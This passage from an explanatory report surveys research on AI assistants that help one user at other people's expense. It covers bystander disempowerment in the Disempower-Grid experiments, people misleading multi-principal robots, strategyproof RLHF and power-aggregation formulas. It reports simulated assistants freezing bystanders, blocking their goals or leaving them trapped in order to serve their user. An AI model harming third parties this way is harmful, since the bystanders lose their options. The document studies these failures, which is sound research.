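The assistants described so far each serve one person, but other people often share the same space or software. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (November 2025, revised 2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for colleagues to organise their own work. An earlier abstract on the same problem, *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), is motivated by care settings, where an assistant for one person works among relatives and carers. Chatbots already affect people other than their users. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) describes parents on shared family accounts who read their children's prompts and restrict what they ask.

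Suppose a trolley blocks the person's way in the corridor, so they have no influence over where they end up. The robot moves the trolley and leaves it in front of a neighbour's door. The person can now go left or right, which gives them 1 bit of influence. The neighbour used to go in or stay out equally often, so they had 1 bit and now have none. A robot that maximises the person's influence counts the person's gain but not the neighbour's loss.

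### Measuring what a bystander loses

An assistant can disempower people it is not serving, which *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* calls *bystander disempowerment*. The paper measures it by adding up the bystander's effective empowerment over time, with discounting, once with the trained assistant and once with a reference assistant in the same place. The trained assistant disempowers the bystander if the total is lower with it than with the reference assistant. The bystander's total is not used in training.

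The result depends on the baseline for comparison. The researchers' "no assistance" baseline is an assistant that acts at random, which sometimes frees the bystander by moving a box that traps them. An assistant that leaves the box alone therefore counts as disempowering the bystander, even though the box would also have stayed there with no assistant present.

The experiments also measure something slightly different from the definition. The simulated bystander always takes the shortest path to a goal that is part of the state, so, as with ESR, their effective empowerment by the definition would be close to zero however free they were. The program instead tries each of the bystander's possible first actions, has everyone move at random for two more steps, and calculates how much the first action reveals about where the bystander ends up. This measure depends more on what the bystander could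 do than on what they actually do, which probably makes it better for people whose wishes the assistant ignores.

### When small trade-offs add up

The paper's theorem concerns *local trade-off actions*. Compared with what the reference assistant would do in the same state, such an action raises the user's future empowerment by at least some amount and lowers the bystander's by at least δ. The argument has four steps:

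1. Over all the states the assistant visits, add up how much more likely it is than the reference to choose a trade-off action, with later steps discounted. Call the total η.
2. Each extra trade-off action costs the bystander at least δ, so together they cost at least η × δ.
3. Let ε be the most that the bystander can gain from everything else the assistant does differently.
4. If ηδ > ε, the bystander ends up with less empowerment than under the reference.

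With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted steps of a long episode add up to 100. If the assistant is 8 percentage points more likely than the reference to choose a trade-off action at every step, η is 8. If the bystander loses 0.5 bits from each of these actions, the total loss is at least 4 bits, and the bystander loses overall unless the assistant's other actions give them at least that much.

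By this report's own check, Step 2 can count the same loss several times. The definition measures each loss from the present to the end of the episode, so it counts one future loss again for every action that leads up to it. Suppose the robot pushes the trolley towards the neighbour's door for ten steps, for the person's benefit, and the tenth push blocks the door, so the neighbour loses 1 bit. At each step, the reference assistant has an even chance of turning aside for good. Each push then lowers the neighbour's prospects by at least 0.5 bits compared with the reference, and the robot is 50 percentage points more likely to push. That gives η = 5 and a loss of at least 2.5 bits, although the neighbour loses only 1. If the robot had earlier done the neighbour a favour worth 2 bits, the condition 2.5 > 2 would hold, yet the neighbour would be 1 bit better off.

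The theorem holds if ε also covers the double counting. But then it means only that the bystander loses when the losses exceed the gains, and it can't be used to predict which assistants will choose trade-off actions. That has to be determined from the experiments.

### Disempower-Grid

The researchers built Disempower-Grid, a set of small simulated worlds, for this purpose. A program scatters walls on a 5 × 5 grid, then puts the user on a square with few open neighbours and places boxes beside it, so the user starts boxed in. It gives the user and the bystander a goal each, keeps the remaining boxes off the bystander's shortest path, and discards the layout if the boxes cut the bystander off from their goal. Whenever either reaches a goal, a new one appears elsewhere.

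The researchers tested four types of assistant, each on its own 100 random layouts. The first two have a body that takes up a square. One can only push the boxes next to it, and the other can also pull them. The third has no body and can move any box at any time. The fourth can do the same and also freeze the bystander for three steps.

Each type trained once to maximise the user's empowerment and once to get the user to their goal. The researchers call the second objective goal inference, but according to the paper's appendix this assistant could see the user's goal, so its results don't include the effects of wrong guesses. The table gives the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander:

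| Assistant | Maximises user's empowerment | Pursues user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Pushes and pulls boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Moves any box | 31% | 58% |
| Moves any box and can freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two columns use the same layouts, so the differences between them come from the objective. These differences are small enough to be chance in the first two rows but highly significant in the last two, which supports the researchers' view that the objective matters more when the assistant can do more.

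More capable assistants were not steadily worse for the bystander. Under the empowerment objective, the rate fell from 56% to 31% when the assistant had no body and could move any box. The researchers suggest that such an assistant has more ways to help the user and so gets in the bystander's way less often. The further fall to 27% could be due to chance. It may also reflect an easier baseline, because a random assistant that can freeze people will sometimes do so.

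Under the goal objective, giving the assistant the power to freeze the bystander raised the rate from 58% to 96%. In the layouts the researchers examined, the assistant froze the bystander whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. The researchers think it treated these movements as interference. The empowerment assistant calculates its score as if the bystander moved at random, which they think gives it less reason to stop the bystander.

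The definition behind the 27% to 96% range counts any fall, however small. If the researchers applied it that way, an assistant with no systematic effect on the bystander would show a fall in about half the layouts, so the rates between 43% and 61% are weak evidence of harm. Layouts that start with a boxed-in user on 25 squares are also more cramped than most shared spaces. The 96% is strong evidence, and better goal inference would not have helped the bystander in that case, because the assistant already knew exactly what its user wanted.

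Bystanders lost out in several ways. Under the empowerment objective, but not the goal objective, the assistant that could only push sometimes shoved boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. The assistant that could also pull sometimes built a narrow gap out of boxes and stood in it until the user came that way. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner and the assistant left them there, because the user's goal never appeared at that spot.

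One remedy is to add the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's objective. The researchers tried this in 110 layouts where each goal also required a key. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander reached more goals and the user reached fewer. The researchers gave the two people equal weight and note that nobody knows the right weights. The assistant would also need to know what every bystander can do.

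### When several people teach one robot

An assistance game has the same gap. The shared reward belongs to one person, so the neighbour counts only as far as that person cares about them. A designer can close the gap by having the robot serve both. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that acts for several people, its *principals*, and tries to maximise a combination of their rewards, such as the sum.

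When a robot has several principals, they no longer share one reward with it. The robot maximizes the total of everyone's rewards while each person pursues their own, so a person may gain by misleading the robot instead of teaching it.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal share an office. Ann wants it at 18 degrees, Cal at 19 and Ben at 22. Each shows the robot a setting, and the robot uses the average. If all three are honest, the office is at 19.7 degrees. If Ben shows the robot 29 degrees instead, the average is exactly 22. To find his best lie, Ben multiplies the temperature he wants by the number of people and subtracts the sum of the others' settings.

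A follow-up paper with the same main title, by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), derives this rule for a common form of inverse reinforcement learning that matches the average features of everyone's demonstrations. A computer can quickly work out the best way to mislead the robot, so the difficulty of cheating does not protect against it. In the first paper's test on a 5 × 6 grid, a person did best by being honest when the two people's wishes overlapped, and by misleading the robot when the other person wanted something quite different.

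The researchers illustrate the problem with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its conversations. Within a day, pranksters had taught it to make racist comments, partly by sending it far more extreme material than ordinary users would.

### What social choice theory rules out

A better way of combining demonstrations cannot fully solve this. Allan Gibbard proved in 1978 that if everyone has a best move that doesn't depend on what the others do, the procedure must be a random mixture of procedures in which either one person chooses among a set of possible results or only two results are possible. Fickinger and colleagues applied this result to robots that learn from demonstrations, in cases where the demonstrations matter little to the people who give them.

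Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, obtained a similar limit for models trained on people's ratings. If no rater can ever gain by lying, then in the worst case the trained model achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward, where k is the number of raters. Methods that ignore the possibility of lying can do even worse. In one of the paper's examples, a single rater makes the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad by pretending to care about a feature that matters to nobody.

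These are worst cases, and there are two ways to avoid them. One is to assume that people's preferences take a limited form. If the robot in the office uses the median of the settings it is shown instead of the average, it chooses 19 degrees, and Ben cannot change that by showing it 29. This works because each person has one favourite temperature and likes others less the further away they are. It fails for someone who would be happy at 18 or at 24 but not in between. Kleine Buening and colleagues take the median of the raters' estimated reward parameters, one parameter at a time. Under further assumptions, a rater gains little by lying, and the result approaches the best possible as the numbers of raters and ratings grow.

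The other way is to make people lose something by lying. If Ben has to work at 29 degrees while he teaches the robot, he may prefer to be honest. For a single choice with whole-number rewards up to M, a person who lies loses at least 1 unit of reward during the demonstration and gains at most M afterwards. So if people care more than M times as much about the demonstration as about what the robot does later, honesty is always best for them.

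A weaker incentive for honesty also helps. Suppose three people vote among three options, the robot breaks ties at random, and one voter values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If the other two vote for the second and third options, an honest vote produces a three-way tie worth 0.33 to the voter on average, while voting for the second option gets them 0.4. If the voter receives the option they vote for in addition to the winning option, an honest vote is worth 0.83 and a dishonest one 0.8. Across all possible values, this change cuts the share of voters who could gain by lying from a third to a ninth.

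Honest people can still leave the robot without the information it needs. In an example from the follow-up paper, one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and the other values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option is best for the pair, with a total of 0.8, but neither person would choose it if acting alone. A robot that sees only each person's first choice will pick one of the extremes. To address this, Fickinger and colleagues propose letting people choose repeatedly and granting each option only once, so that later choices reveal the rest of each person's ranking.

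A robot that doesn't use people's actual goals gives them no reason to lie about those goals. But if it favours those with less power, people could gain by seeming less capable than they are.

### Adding up power

Heitzig and Potham want the robot to favour people with less power. They start from individual power, the measure of how many goals a person could reach, and combine it across people as

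P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ I)

The sum runs over everyone, I is each person's power in bits, and a larger ξ (xi) gives more weight to the least powerful. With ξ = 1, someone with no choice adds 1 to the sum, someone with 1 bit adds 0.5 and someone with 10 bits adds 0.001. The smaller the sum, the larger P. Two people with 1 bit each give P = 0. If one has 10 bits and the other none, P is slightly negative, although their total is five times as large.

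This form follows from the axioms for individual power, applied to people instead of goals, with two differences. Someone with unlimited power adds nothing to the sum, and moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one, without reversing their order, raises P.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* proves a limit on sacrificing one person for others. Suppose k + 1 people have 1 bit each, and one of them loses it. Before the loss, the sum is (k + 1) × 2^(−ξ). Afterwards, it is more than 1, because the person with no choice adds 1 and the others add a positive amount however much they gain. So if k is at most 2^ξ − 1, the sum rises, and no gain to the other k people can make up for the loss.

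| ξ | Largest number of others whose gains cannot outweigh one person's last bit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 |
| 33 | About 8.6 billion |

In 2025, Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1, which protects a person's last choice between two options when only one other person would gain from its removal. When two others would gain, the robot would take that choice away if this gave each of them more than four options instead of two.

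Raising ξ has a drawback, because the formula protects all of a weaker person's options, not only the last one. Suppose one person has 100 options and another has 200. With ξ = 1, the robot would take an option from the first if it could give the second at least five more. With ξ = 20, it would not do so even if it could give unlimited options to 230,000 people who already had 200 each. Heitzig and Potham concede that this protection may seem extreme, but defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

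P also falls whenever someone is born, however good their life, because every additional person adds something to the sum. If the robot drops the dead from the sum, P rises when someone dies. To avoid these effects, a designer would have to keep the dead in the sum, counted as having no power, and decide separately how to treat people who don't yet exist. Heitzig and Potham expect problems of population ethics, and of who counts as human, but don't work them out. Their only experiment had one person, so nobody has tested the formula on a group.

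### Whose reward, or whose power

Both approaches leave the designer to decide who counts and how to weigh them:

| Decision | Combining rewards | Combining power |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts | The chosen principals | Everyone in the robot's model |
| Common unit | A scale for each person's reward | Bits, given a list of possible goals |
| Trading one person against another | The sum, or the reward of the worst-off | ξ |

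People's behaviour does not determine the reward scale in the second row, because the Boltzmann model does not fix the unit of reward. Fickinger and colleagues' voting results assume that each person's rewards add up to 1, which gives everyone the same total weight, however strongly they feel. A measure in bits also depends on a choice, which is how the goals are listed. If the list splits one person's hobby into a hundred goals, that person appears more powerful, and the robot gives less weight to what they lose.

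Heitzig and Potham's rule for combining the approaches lets the robot help its user only in ways that don't reduce total human power. This rule would not protect the neighbour in the corridor. Before the robot moves the trolley, the user has 0 bits and the neighbour has 1. Afterwards, the user has 1 and the neighbour has 0. Because the formula treats everyone alike, P is the same before and after the move, whatever ξ is, so the rule allows the robot to free its user by shutting the neighbour out.
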